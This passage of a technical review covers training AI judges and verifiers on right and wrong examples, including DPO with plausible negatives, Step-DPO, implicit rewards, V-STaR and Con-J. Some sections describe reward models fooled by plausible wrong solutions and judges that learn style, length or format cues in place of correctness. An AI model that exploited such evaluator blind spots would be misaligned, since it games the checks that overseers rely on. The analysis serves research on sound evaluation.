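$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\,r_{\text{rm}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{cot}} & \text{good format, wrong answer} \\ 0.5\,r_{\text{cot}} & \text{good format, right answer} \\ -1 & \text{bad format} \end{cases}$$

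Here r_rm is a reward model's score for the solution, and r_cot is a language model's rating of the reasoning for relevance, consistency and similar qualities. Both range from 0 to 1. The penalty for bad format stops the model from earning the top reward by garbling its answer.

The researchers then ran DPO on three models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Each pair consisted of a correct solution from the model itself and a wrong one from the new source. The table gives average scores over five mathematics benchmarks and two science benchmarks. These averages are recalculated from the individual scores because the published ones divide the sum of seven scores by eight.

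| Further training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| SFT on wrong solutions | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |
| DPO with ordinary wrong solutions | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| DPO with plausible wrong solutions | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Training on plausible negatives gives scores 0.9 to 5.0 points higher than training on ordinary ones, but only 0.3 to 0.6 points higher than no further training. (The abstract gives the improvement as 2.03%.) Much of the advantage over ordinary negatives therefore comes from ordinary negatives lowering scores. In the 3B model, ordinary negatives cut the score on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, from 32% to 21%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model may have stopped giving its answers in a readable form.

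Format also mattered when the researchers applied DPO to the 7B model without the earlier reinforcement learning. Plausible negatives raised its mathematics average from 33.3 to 34.5. When the researchers removed the format terms from the reward, so that the negatives could break the format, the average fell to 31.5. One would expect this if bad format worked like the telltale opening.

A version of Qwen2.5-7B wrote all the plausible negatives, while the model in training wrote the right solutions, so that model may have been able to recognize even the plausible negatives by their style. The Llama model, whose own style probably differs most from Qwen's, gained the least, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. The plausible negatives also mostly relied on wrong facts or theorems, while the ordinary ones mostly contained logical errors, so the experiment can't separate the effect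 of plausibility from that of error type.

The reward model in this study is an evaluator that learned from right and wrong solutions. It ranked 98.9% of 14,181 pairs of right and wrong solutions correctly. On pairs built from a standard mathematics test, it ranked 81.4% correctly, compared with 72.7% for GPT-4.1. But plausible wrong solutions generally scored much like correct ones. On one problem, a plausible wrong solution scored +3.34, a correct solution +3.21 and an ordinary wrong solution −3.13. The paper presents this as proof that its negative examples are good. It also suggests that the evaluator had learned what ordinary wrong solutions look like without learning to check the mathematics. The test was harsh because the model that wrote the plausible wrong solutions had been trained specifically to score well with this evaluator. An obvious next step would be to retrain the evaluator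 on the solutions that fooled it.

### Near misses

A near miss is an example that is wrong in only a small way. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, varied how near the miss was. They fine-tuned one copy of a language model on right answers to multiple-choice questions and another copy on wrong answers. To answer a new question, they picked the option with the highest value of

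$$\log p_{\text{right}}(a \mid q) - \log p_{\text{wrong}}(a \mid q)$$

This acts as a penalty when the choice is made, although both copies learned by imitation. The wrong answers came from one of three places. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", the options were:

- "salt water", a wrong option from the same question;
- "reduce the energy requirements", from another question in the same science test;
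- "is playing the piano", from an unrelated test.

Mistral-7B answered 60% of the science questions correctly before training and 66% after training on right answers alone. Combining that model with a copy trained on near misses raised accuracy to 81%. Most of the gain came from doubling the near misses from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 points. Hamdan and Yuret argue that so few wrong answers can't have taught the model the facts it needed, so it must have known them already.

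However, the unrelated answers also raised accuracy, to about 70%, even though they contain no information about which scientific claims are false. Subtracting their likelihood may simply correct for answers that use common words and would be likely after any question. So part of the benefit of a wrong example can be unrelated to its error.

Near misses can also contain giveaways. In HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, the same method raised accuracy from 85% to 96%. People wrote the right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the second copy may partly have learned to recognise machine-written text. Hiding the questions would test this, since a copy that recognises style would still prefer the right endings. The science questions don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that near misses teach more.

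### Pairs that split at the mistake

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, made the two halves of a pair identical up to the first wrong step. They had a model solve mathematics problems, kept the solutions with wrong answers, and used GPT-4 or people to find the first error, at step k. The model then continued several times from the correct steps before the error. From a continuation that reached the right answer, they took the next step as the preferred one:

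$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_k^+ \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_k^+ \mid x, s_{<k})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_k^- \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_k^- \mid x, s_{<k})}\right)$$

The correct early steps s_{<k} are now part of the prompt, so the loss neither rewards nor penalises them. If a model solves the pencil problem with "3 × 24 = 72, and 72 + 15 = 88", the pair would have "72 + 15 = 87" as the preferred step and "72 + 15 = 88" as the rejected one. The per-step method of Setlur and colleagues also cut wrong solutions off at a bad step, but compared each shortened solution with a complete correct one.

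With 5,000 training pairs, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 54.8% on MATH to 55.0% with ordinary DPO and 55.8% with Step-DPO. A 72-billion-parameter model went from 61.7% to 62.5% with DPO and 64.1% with Step-DPO. The gains are small, but Step-DPO gained more in both models. *GPO* (2025) reports a similar advantage for pairs that branch at a critical step, which beat whole-solution DPO by about 1 to 7 points in all seven columns of one comparison. Xu, Mao and colleagues object in *Full-Step-DPO* that Step-DPO ignores every step but one and relies heavily on people or GPT-4 to find that step.

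Lai and colleagues also tried preferred steps written by GPT-4, while the wrong steps still came from the model itself. The 7-billion-parameter model then reached only 55.1%, so most of the gain disappeared. They attribute this to the low probability the model gives GPT-4's text, which makes that text hard to learn. A difference in style would explain the drop equally well, because if GPT-4 writes every right step and the model writes every wrong one, the model can tell them apart without checking any arithmetic.

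Splitting at the mistake doesn't remove every giveaway. In the example pair that Lai and colleagues print, the right step is more than twice as long as the wrong one. If that were typical, the method would also teach the model to write longer steps.

### When imitating wrong solutions works

The results so far suggest that a wrong example should differ from a right one in the mistake itself. But Tian and colleagues found that models sometimes learned more from imitating wrong solutions than right ones. In one comparison, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on reasoning about general-knowledge questions and then gave it four mathematics tests. It averaged 38.35 after training on traces with wrong answers and 35.36 after training on traces with right ones.

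That gap is fragile because most of it comes from one test of 40 problems, on which the two versions solved 16 and 12. Over the other three tests, the version trained on wrong traces leads by only 0.6 points. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the version trained on right traces led by 1.0 point, and in the 32-billion-parameter model there was no difference. The advantage of wrong traces in general reasoning, after training on mathematics, is much steadier, at 10 to 15 points in all five models.

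Tian and colleagues attribute this partly to the many valid steps in wrong traces. In one example, a model reads a graph as 40 miles per grid line instead of 20, then reasons correctly to a speed of 64 miles per hour, twice the true figure. They also argue that the variety of mistakes, which they sorted into 22 patterns, stops a model from memorising a narrow style of solution. In support, they show that the loss on wrong traces fell more gradually during training, and that the resulting models spread their probability over more possible next words.

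The first part of this explanation is plausible, but their own data cast doubt on the second. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to diagnose each wrong trace. It classified 2,599 of the 3,660 wrong mathematics traces (71%) as marking errors, where either the reference answer was wrong or the program had failed to read a correct answer. Most of the "wrong" mathematics traces may therefore have been right. The share was only 23% among the general-knowledge traces. If varied mistakes caused the benefit, it should be smaller in the mathematics set, but it was larger. The two sets differ in other ways, so this isn't conclusive.

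Difficulty is another possible explanation, because models make more mistakes on harder problems. Tian and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong traces and dropped very long ones, but they don't mention matching them by problem. *OpenCodeReasoning* (2025) found the same surprising result in programming. Training on 151,251 incorrect solutions gave a score of 52.3% on a coding test, against 47.0% for the same number of correct ones. The researchers then found that the incorrect solutions came from harder questions. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), training on 1,000 unfiltered traces gave 50.0% on a 30-problem competition, against 43.3% for training on only the 421 correct ones, a difference of two problems. Removing the incorrect traces removed more than half of the data, including most of the long attempts at hard problems.

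A fairer comparison takes right and wrong traces from the same problems, as *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) did for most of its data. One task was Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Three models that started close to zero reached 16% to 21% after imitating wrong traces and 34% to 38% after imitating right ones. The models did learn from wrong traces, but they improved about twice as much with right ones.

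Chandra and colleagues also found that a model learned more from human-written solutions after a language model had paraphrased them. The paraphrasing was meant to keep the mathematics the same and change only the style, bringing it closer to how the model already wrote. A small Gemma model scored higher on a mathematics test after training on model-written traces with wrong answers than after training on correct human solutions. Style can therefore outweigh correctness, so it is dangerous to let style differ between right and wrong examples.

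Other studies also find that correctness matters, at least when the amount of data is equal. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022), 28% of the traces with right answers to questions about dates contained wrong reasoning. Models trained on hand-checked traces did 5 to 8% better than models trained on the same number of unchecked ones. When the sets were not matched in size, models trained on the larger, unchecked set did better. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), removing incorrect programs from the training data improved first-attempt accuracy on three coding tests, even though this discarded up to 72% of the data.

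Tian and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence that mistakes are useful to imitate.

### Traces from another problem

All of these studies assume that a model uses the content of the steps it learns from. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with mazes, where a program can check every step. They trained small language models from scratch on 500,000 examples, each containing a maze, a record of a standard search algorithm exploring it, and a correct path. For a second set of models, they shuffled the search records so that each maze kept its own correct path but came with another maze's record.

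On mazes of the kind used in training, models trained without search records solved 10%, those trained with correct records solved 80%, and those trained with shuffled records solved 83%. On a different, more cave-like kind of maze, models trained with correct records solved 56% and those trained with shuffled records solved 89%. Further training with GRPO raised the correct-record model's score on the cave-like mazes to 89%, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid record of the steps that were supposed to explain them fell from 81% to 43%.

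Mixtures of right and shuffled records did worse than either kind alone, at least until most of the records were shuffled. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. Unlike ordinary negative examples, the shuffled records had correct final answers, so outcome labels would mark them all as right. The experiment is therefore most informative about positive examples. In a judge, the equivalent would be a correct verdict after a rationale about two other answers.

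*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, found limits to this result using artificial word problems of adjustable length. Models trained on traces from other problems still solved 82% of problems within the range of lengths they had trained on, but these were mostly short. They solved almost every problem with up to four operations but only 20% of those with fifteen. On problems longer than any in training, they scored about 17%, close to the 15% they would have scored by always answering zero. Models trained on valid traces scored 58% to 83% on these longer problems.

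A model can apparently learn to answer short problems directly and treat the trace as filler, but for long problems it needs relevant steps, even if they are imperfect. Lightly scrambling the training traces did not reduce accuracy even on the longest problems, although none of the resulting traces passed the checker. Heavier scrambling halved accuracy. Judging may often resemble a short problem, because there are only two verdicts and a capable model may see which answer is better before it writes anything. If so, a judge could learn to give good verdicts from training pairs while learning very little from their rationales.

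### What a good negative holds constant

A well-made wrong judgment should come from the same model and prompt as the right one, with a similar length and format and, as far as possible, the same text up to the mistake. Each problem should have both right and wrong judgments, so that difficulty doesn't predict the label. Someone also has to check that the mistake is real, because many of the traces that Tian and colleagues treated as wrong may have been correct.

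A developer can go further and use the same judgments twice, with the labels reversed. Take these two judgments of the pencil problem:

- "Answer B sets out its steps clearly, but its first step is wrong, so the better answer is A."
- "Answer B sets out its steps clearly, and its first step is correct, so the better answer is B."

In the original problem, the judgment for A is right. Now move the slip, so that answer A says 3 × 24 = 62 and answer B, still with its numbered steps, says 72. The judgment for B becomes the right one. A judge that ignores the two answers must prefer the same judgment both times. If d is the bracket in the DPO loss for the original problem, it is −d for the altered one, and the average loss is

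$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log \sigma(d) - \log \sigma(-d)\big] \;\geq\; \log 2 = 0.693$$

To lower its loss, this judge has to use something in the answers that changes with the slip. The opening, length, tone and layout don't change, so learning to prefer, say, numbered steps won't help. The judge could still learn to look for the number 62, so the data would need many different slips.

A quick way to check existing data is to train a small classifier to tell right judgments from wrong ones by their text alone, with the question and both answers hidden. If it does much better than chance on new pairs, a judge could use the same cues.

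Close matching has a drawback, because pairs that a model represents as very similar are also the most prone to likelihood displacement. When two judgments differ only in the words "wrong" and "correct", training could lower the probability of both and raise that of a vaguer word, such as "unclear".

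## What does an evaluator learn when it scores answers by their likelihood?

DPO provides a simple way to train the kind of verifier that scores an answer by the likelihood of its text.

### The reward inside a DPO model

The best model under the objective behind DPO multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r gives β times a log-ratio, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt and so drops out of any comparison. What remains is the implicit reward, written here with the log-ratio as a difference of two logarithms:

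$$\hat r(x, y) = \beta \big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

With this definition, the DPO loss becomes −log σ(r̂_preferred − r̂_rejected), the same loss that trains a conventional evaluator with a scoring head. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) points out that a DPO run therefore also produces a reward model. This reward model is implicit because no part of the network outputs the score directly.

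A verifier can rank answers by this log-ratio or by their raw likelihood, and the two rankings can differ. Suppose the reference model assigns a log-likelihood of −20 to the correct pencil answer, A, and −10 to the neatly numbered wrong answer, B. After training, the log-likelihoods are −18 for A and −14 for B. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are +0.2 for A and −0.4 for B, so A ranks first by log-ratio even though B still has the higher raw likelihood.

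Raw orderings are hard to correct. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue preferences. At the lowest held-out loss, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ordered wrongly. They also proved that training corrects a pair only once its loss falls to −log σ(βc), where c is the reference model's log-likelihood advantage for the rejected answer. In the pencil example c is 10, so the loss has to fall from 0.693 to 0.313, and it has only reached 0.437. If c were 50, the loss would have to fall to 0.007.

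### V-STaR: choosing among 64 solutions

*V-STaR* was an early and influential test of a DPO verifier. The researchers used LLaMA 2 and CodeLLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and tested them on GSM8K and on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. They fine-tuned a generator on the original training data and had it write 16 solutions to each problem. They then sorted the solutions into right and wrong by checking the final answer or running test cases on the code. They added the right solutions to the generator's training data and all of the solutions to the verifier's.

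They then retrained the generator and repeated the process, for three rounds in all, so later mistakes came from a better generator. At the end, they paired right and wrong solutions to the same problem and trained the verifier on the pairs with DPO, using the first fine-tuned model as the reference.

At test time the generator writes many candidates and the verifier picks one. To measure this, the researchers sorted N candidates by score, from the highest (j = 1) down, and calculated how often the top one in a random subset of k would be right:

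$$\text{Best-of-}k = \sum_{j=1}^{N-k+1} c_j \binom{N-j}{k-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

Here c_j is 1 if candidate j is right and 0 otherwise. With four candidates in the order right, wrong, right, wrong, Best-of-2 is (3 + 1)/6, or 0.67, compared with 0.5 for a random pick.

When choosing from 64 candidates, the system beat earlier self-improvement and verification methods by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming. Part of this gain comes from extra computation, because the self-improvement methods without a verifier got only one attempt at each problem. Majority voting is a fairer comparison because it also uses every candidate, picking the most common answer. The verifier clearly beat it on GSM8K with up to 64 candidates, although its lead shrank slightly beyond that. Three rounds of data collection also worked better than one round with the same number of samples.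 Most of the benefit of extra candidates came from the first 16.

The gains carried over to harder tests without further training. The mathematics system did better than its rivals on 150 problems from MATH, and the programming system did better on HumanEval, another coding test. However, the MATH problems all came from the lowest difficulty level and had plain numerical answers.

The researchers also trained a classifier-style verifier, which predicts whether a solution is right, on the same data. On GSM8K it could not make good use of more than four candidates, and on MBPP it did worse than the DPO verifier with more than 16. But they trained both with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, and this may have hurt the classifier more. *Generative Verifiers* later reported that DPO verifiers did worse than a model trained to answer "Is the answer correct?" with "Yes" or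 "No", while a carefully tuned classifier did nearly as well as that model. A researcher who had also worked on *V-STaR* produced the DPO baselines in the later study, so inexperience with the method is unlikely to explain their weaker results.

Both studies ranked solutions by raw likelihood, and *Generative Verifiers* found that this worked better than the implicit reward. This is probably consistent with Chen and colleagues' result. Raw log-likelihood is the log-ratio plus the reference model's own log-likelihood, so it combines what the model learned from DPO with the reference model's ranking. Including that ranking helps if the reference model already gives correct solutions a higher likelihood, as a model fine-tuned on correct school mathematics may well do. It would do harm on general chat, where Chen and colleagues found that reference models often order the pairs wrongly.

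### Better at choosing, worse at solving

A DPO verifier is a language model, so it can also try to solve the problems itself. *V-STaR* tracked how well the verifier chose among candidate solutions and how well it solved problems on GSM8K during training, at three values of β. Within about 2,000 updates, the verifier had become much better at choosing among 64 candidates but worse at solving problems itself.

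Likelihood displacement can produce this combination. Suppose a right candidate starts with a log-likelihood of −20 and a wrong one with −18, and training takes them to −40 and −60. The right solution becomes almost 500 million times less likely, but it now ranks first instead of second. The lost probability may have gone to broken text, but the verifier only scores candidates and doesn't have to write any, so broken text that nobody submits never gets a score. The researchers did not measure where the probability went, so displacement is a plausible but undemonstrated cause of the decline.

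Chen and colleagues saw a similar split in chat models. Early in DPO training, the model ordered more pairs correctly by raw likelihood and also wrote answers that an automatic evaluator preferred more often. As the model moved further from its starting point, the ordering kept improving but the answers got worse, even though the loss on held-out data was still falling.

In the extreme case, a model can verify answers that it cannot produce at all. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved that an implicit reward can separate right answers from wrong ones by a margin δ even if

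$$\pi(\text{right answers} \mid x) \;\leq\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{right answers} \mid x)\cdot e^{\delta/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, the factor on the right is 148. A model that starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of answering correctly could therefore become a perfect verifier while that chance stays below one in six million.

The experiment used graphs with ten points, where a right answer is a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. After training on 1,000 graphs, a 1-billion-parameter model that scored answers by their likelihood ranked a valid route above an invalid one in 99.3% of new cases, compared with 98.0% for a version with a scoring head. When asked to produce a route, the likelihood-scoring model failed on every graph, including the ones it had trained on.

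A judge that must write its reasons has no such protection, because it relies on the text it writes. If correct diagnoses and common mistakes both become less likely, the judge will write whatever has replaced them and base its verdict on that. The ranking of likelihoods is enough only at the final token, where the judge chooses between A and B after writing its rationale.

Even a silent verifier is only partly protected. It must correctly rank solutions it has never seen, and the likelihood of a right solution could fall more than that of a wrong one. Whether that happens depends on what the ranking is based on.

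### Scoring tokens and scoring meaning

Razin and colleagues compared implicit rewards with scoring heads. Both kinds of evaluator started from the same language model and used the same training pairs and loss. They differed only in how they turned the network's output into a score.

For the theory, they first assumed that training leaves the model's hidden embeddings unchanged. After one update on a pair, the scoring head's reward for some new answer y′ changes in proportion to

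$$\langle h_{y'},\; h_{y^+} - h_{y^-} \rangle$$

where each h is the hidden embedding after the model has read the whole answer. The new answer gains if the model represents it more like the preferred answer than like the rejected one. Its exact words matter only through that representation.

Training changes the implicit reward of a new answer by a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new answer and one from a training answer. Each term multiplies the inner product of the two hidden embeddings by a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. For a preferred training answer, the coefficient is positive when the tokens match and often negative when they differ but could fill the same place, as is usual with synonyms.

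Suppose a solution to the pencil problem is about to state its total, and each possible total is a single token. The evaluator is trained to score "87" above "77". The table shows how this training affects four endings, two of which are not in the training data. The scoring head's results assume that the hidden embedding has one coordinate that is +1 for the right total and −1 for a wrong one, and another that shows whether the total is written in digits or words.

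| Ending | Probability before | Change in implicit reward | Change in scoring head's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "87" (preferred) | 0.4 | +0.8 | +2 |
| "77" (rejected) | 0.2 | −1.2 | −2 |
| "eighty-seven" (new) | 0.3 | −0.2 | +2 |
| "seventy-seven" (new) | 0.1 | −0.2 | −2 |

Each column has its own arbitrary scale. Under the implicit reward, the two new endings lose the same amount, so the verifier has learned nothing about which of them is right. Training changed only the logits of "87" and "77", and rescaling slightly lowered the probability of the other endings. The scoring head gets both new endings right, but only because the embedding already separated right totals from wrong ones. If the model represented digits and words but not correctness, the head couldn't tell which new ending was right.

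Razin and colleagues prove the general version for one-token answers. On tokens that never appeared in training, the implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy however long training lasts. The scoring head eventually orders a pair correctly whenever the direction that best separates the training data does. Real training changes the hidden embeddings, and real answers have many tokens, so the theorem predicts a tendency, and experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect.

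### Paraphrases and new subjects

In the most controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues trained four small models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. The scoring heads and the implicit rewards both ranked every original pair of responses correctly, including pairs for new statements. When the researchers reworded the responses, for example from "A truthful reply is yes" to "My response would be certainly", the scoring heads still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards were right on about 2% of them.

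A score of 2% is far worse than guessing, so training had taught the wrong order for the new wording. One possible reason is that both reworded agreements begin with "My", as did half of the disagreements in training ("My judgement: no"). If that one word caused the result, it would support the claim that implicit rewards depend on particular tokens, but a different set of paraphrases might then have scored closer to 50%.

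The larger experiments used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each kind of evaluator ordered correctly, averaged over the models.

| Training data | Test | Scoring head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New pairs of the same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
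| Mathematics | New pairs of the same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The fifth row is the most worrying for anyone using likelihood to check reasoning. An evaluator that was almost perfect on one set of mathematics problems did little better than guessing on another, while the scoring head lost no accuracy. High accuracy on familiar data did not predict this drop.

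The third row shows the reverse: after training on chat, implicit rewards beat scoring heads by ten points on mathematics and code. The researchers leave the reason to future work. So a scoring head's lower sensitivity to wording doesn't make it better at recognising sound reasoning in general. The researchers did rule out some other explanations for the gap, which remained both when they trained scoring heads on the embeddings of every token in the answer and when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward.

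In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) had already found a smaller gap. The two kinds of evaluator were about equal on familiar data. On data from other sources, the scoring head won over 90% of comparisons, and the implicit reward trailed by 3 points on average and 7 at most. The choice of evaluator also affected the models trained on its labels. After two further rounds of DPO on newly labelled pairs, a small chat model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% when a scoring head labelled the pairs, and to 11.1% when the implicit reward did. The two studies share an author, so they aren't fully independent. They disagree about familiar chat data, where the later study found a gap of more than ten points.

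The success of *V-STaR* is compatible with this. Its right and wrong training solutions came from the same generators, so style did little to distinguish them. Its test candidates came from a closely related generator that used similar wording, so the most damaging shift in the later experiments was largely absent, even on the harder tests.

### A good score without a located error

Later papers have mostly built on these findings without repeating the comparison. For example, *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites the findings as a reason to look for more stable rewards.

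 That paper attributes the noise in implicit rewards to the difficulty of dividing one outcome among many tokens.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines this difficulty. An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so it gives every step a score without separate labels for the steps, but outcome labels constrain only the total. If a right solution to the pencil problem needs a total reward of 2, assigning all of it to the multiplication fits the label as well as assigning all of it to the layout.

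Their remedy keeps the log-ratio but trains it at every point in the solution. After t tokens, the score is

$$\bar v(t) = \frac{\beta}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

and the loss pushes it up at every t if the solution ends in a right answer, and down if it doesn't. A correct early step appears in both successful and failed solutions, so its label averages out to the chance of success from that point.

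The researchers tested a 0.6-billion-parameter model on ProcessBench, which asks an evaluator to find the errors in a solution's steps. A DPO-trained implicit reward had an F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy, of 27.8 out of 100, and their method scored 39.1. The gap was much smaller when the task was only to pick the best of several complete solutions, where the implicit reward scored 25.1% and their method 28.1%. One evaluator can therefore be nearly as good as another at choosing solutions but much worse at finding what is wrong with them. The model is very small and the researchers were testing their own method, so the exact gap may not hold elsewhere.

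Newer systems for choosing among solutions tend to read the candidates instead of scoring their likelihood. Models like the one in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) now do *V-STaR*'s task. That model has 1.7 billion parameters, was trained by reinforcement learning to select among candidates, and consistently beat majority voting. Razin and colleagues also tested an evaluator that reads an answer and gives the probability of "Yes, this is a good response". It handled paraphrases as well as a scoring head did. Because the answer is part of the prompt, training no longer raises or lowers the probability of its words.

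A judge reads the answers in the same way, which should make its verdicts less dependent on how the answers are worded. But DPO still trains the judge on the exact words of its rationale, so making "its first step is wrong" more likely could make "its first step is incorrect" less likely, although the two mean the same thing.

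## Do judges get better when trained on right and wrong judgments?

Training judges on pairs of right and wrong judgments usually makes their verdicts more accurate, and in most direct comparisons it helps more than training them only to imitate right ones. Much of the evidence comes from two systems: Con-J, which learned from its own judgments, and Salesforce's SFR-Judge, which learned mostly from those of a large teacher model. Both can compare answers almost as accurately without writing any reasons, so their better verdicts are weak evidence of better reasoning.

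### Learning from its own judgments

In *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, the conference version of the Con-J paper, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model. They took about 120,000 pairs of answers in creative writing, 50,000 in school mathematics and 50,000 in programming from their own commercial datasets. One person chose the better answer in each pair and another checked the choice.

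The training pairs came from ordinary samples of the model's judgments and from judgments it wrote after a true or false hint. The published algorithm adds a hinted pair for every question, even where the ordinary judgments disagreed. Training then minimised the DPO loss plus an SFT term with a weight of 10⁻⁶. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Evaluator | Creative writing | Mathematics | Code |
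|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| SFT on right judgments only | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Con-J without hinted judgments | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Con-J without the SFT term | 72.2 | 81.3 | 70.3 |
| Con-J without rationales | 72.6 | 84.1 | 71.0 |
| Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Scoring head, same preference data | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4o | 55.6 | 74.8 | 68.1 |

Imitating right judgments raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, while training on both right and wrong judgments raised it by 8 to 22. The learning rate may explain part of this difference. Con-J's peak learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is normal for DPO but low for SFT. If the imitation-only judge used the same rate, it may have barely trained.

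The hinted judgments added 11 points in creative writing and almost 8 in mathematics. This is surprising because the squeezing effect makes off-policy negatives risky. The hints probably helped by letting the model train on questions it always gets wrong. Without hints, those questions provide no right judgment to learn from, so training skips them even though they are where the model most needs help. Hints also increased the number of training pairs.

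Removing the SFT term lowered accuracy by 3.7 points in mathematics and made almost no difference elsewhere. In an appendix, Ye and colleagues report the average DPO reward of right judgments on test questions after training without this term. It was −0.73 in creative writing, −0.46 in code and −2.37 in mathematics. These negative rewards are a sign of likelihood displacement in a trained judge. Displacement was strongest in mathematics, the one subject where accuracy fell noticeably.

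But such a weak term seems unlikely to have prevented the damage. With β at 0.1, DPO would initially push on a right judgment 50,000 times as strongly as the SFT term. Ye and colleagues kept the SFT term's weight small because all the right judgments share one rigid format, which imitation quickly makes more likely. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant, but the test compared verdicts on the same questions, and two identical training runs might also differ by a few points.

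The judge also learned from the negatives to be brief, which is useful but has nothing to do with sound reasoning. Ye and colleagues limited judgments to 512 tokens and counted any that reached the limit before giving a verdict as negative. When they didn't count these as negative, the judge's outputs grew longer during training.

On RewardBench, a widely used collection of answer pairs with known preferences, a version of Con-J trained on public data improved most on difficult chat questions, where its accuracy rose from 44.8% to 79.6%. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 87.1% on reasoning and stayed at 91.3% on ordinary chat.

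### Better reasons that support the verdict less

Training without rationales gave about the same accuracy as training with them. Ye and colleagues suggest that the answers already contain their working, so the judge gains little by writing out more. Across six versions of the mathematics judge, trained on between 2,000 and 64,000 pairs, GPT-4o's ratings of the rationales' correctness rose along with verdict accuracy, but its ratings of how well the rationales agreed with the verdicts fell. Ye and colleagues suspect that the labels, which concern only the verdict, improved the verdicts more than the reasoning.

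Six graduate students found the same pattern when they rated judgments on 100 test questions. The average correctness score was 2.95 out of 5 for the untrained model and 3.47 for Con-J. Agreement fell only slightly, from 2.91 to 2.87 out of 3. GPT-4o's correctness ratings were much less reliable on questions where it preferred the wrong answer. On those questions, their agreement with the students' ratings was only 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Ye and colleagues therefore left such questions out of the comparison of the six versions, so its results describe the easier questions.

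When a rationale did not clearly support its verdict, the verdict was right only 59.9% of the time, compared with 85.0% overall. These rationales were typically noncommittal. One praised "the answer" without saying which, and another criticised both. Low agreement between rationale and verdict is therefore a useful sign that the judge may be guessing. But 59.9% is better than chance, so the judge probably based some verdicts on information it left out of the rationales.

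One example is the judgment about the soldiers, in which the judge chose the correct answer after comparing format and missing the miscalculation. Ye and colleagues reported an agreement score of 1 for it in the first version of the paper and 2 in the conference version. The conference version used reworded scoring instructions, so single ratings deserve little weight.

Another example suggests a problem with the labels. The question asks for the date 30 days before 12 August 2021. Con-J preferred "July 13" to "July 12", and the paper marks this verdict incorrect. Counting back gives 13 July, so the verdict was right and the label was apparently wrong. A training pair with the same mistake would penalise a correct judgment and reward an incorrect one.

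Ye and colleagues also gave the rationales to the untrained model as extra input. Its verdicts improved more when the rationales came from versions of Con-J with more training, and rationales from the final version helped about as much as GPT-4o's. But a rationale usually reveals which answer it supports, so the untrained model could have improved by picking that answer, even if the reasons were poor.

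A small experiment on the quality of the positive examples is more informative. From 12,000 mathematics pairs, the researchers kept the 9,050 in which GPT-4o agreed with the positive judgment's verdict. In 3,181 of these, or 35%, the positive rationale fell short of full marks for correctness or agreement. They trained one judge on these pairs and another on an equal number of pairs with full marks. Accuracy was 64.3% with the weaker rationales and 67.6% with the better ones. The judges' own rationales scored 4.15 and 4.25 for correctness, respectively. Better rationales in the positive examples therefore seem to improve verdicts too, although the weaker ones may have come from harder questions. Comparing good and bad rationales for the same questions would settle this.

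### Planting a bias in the training data

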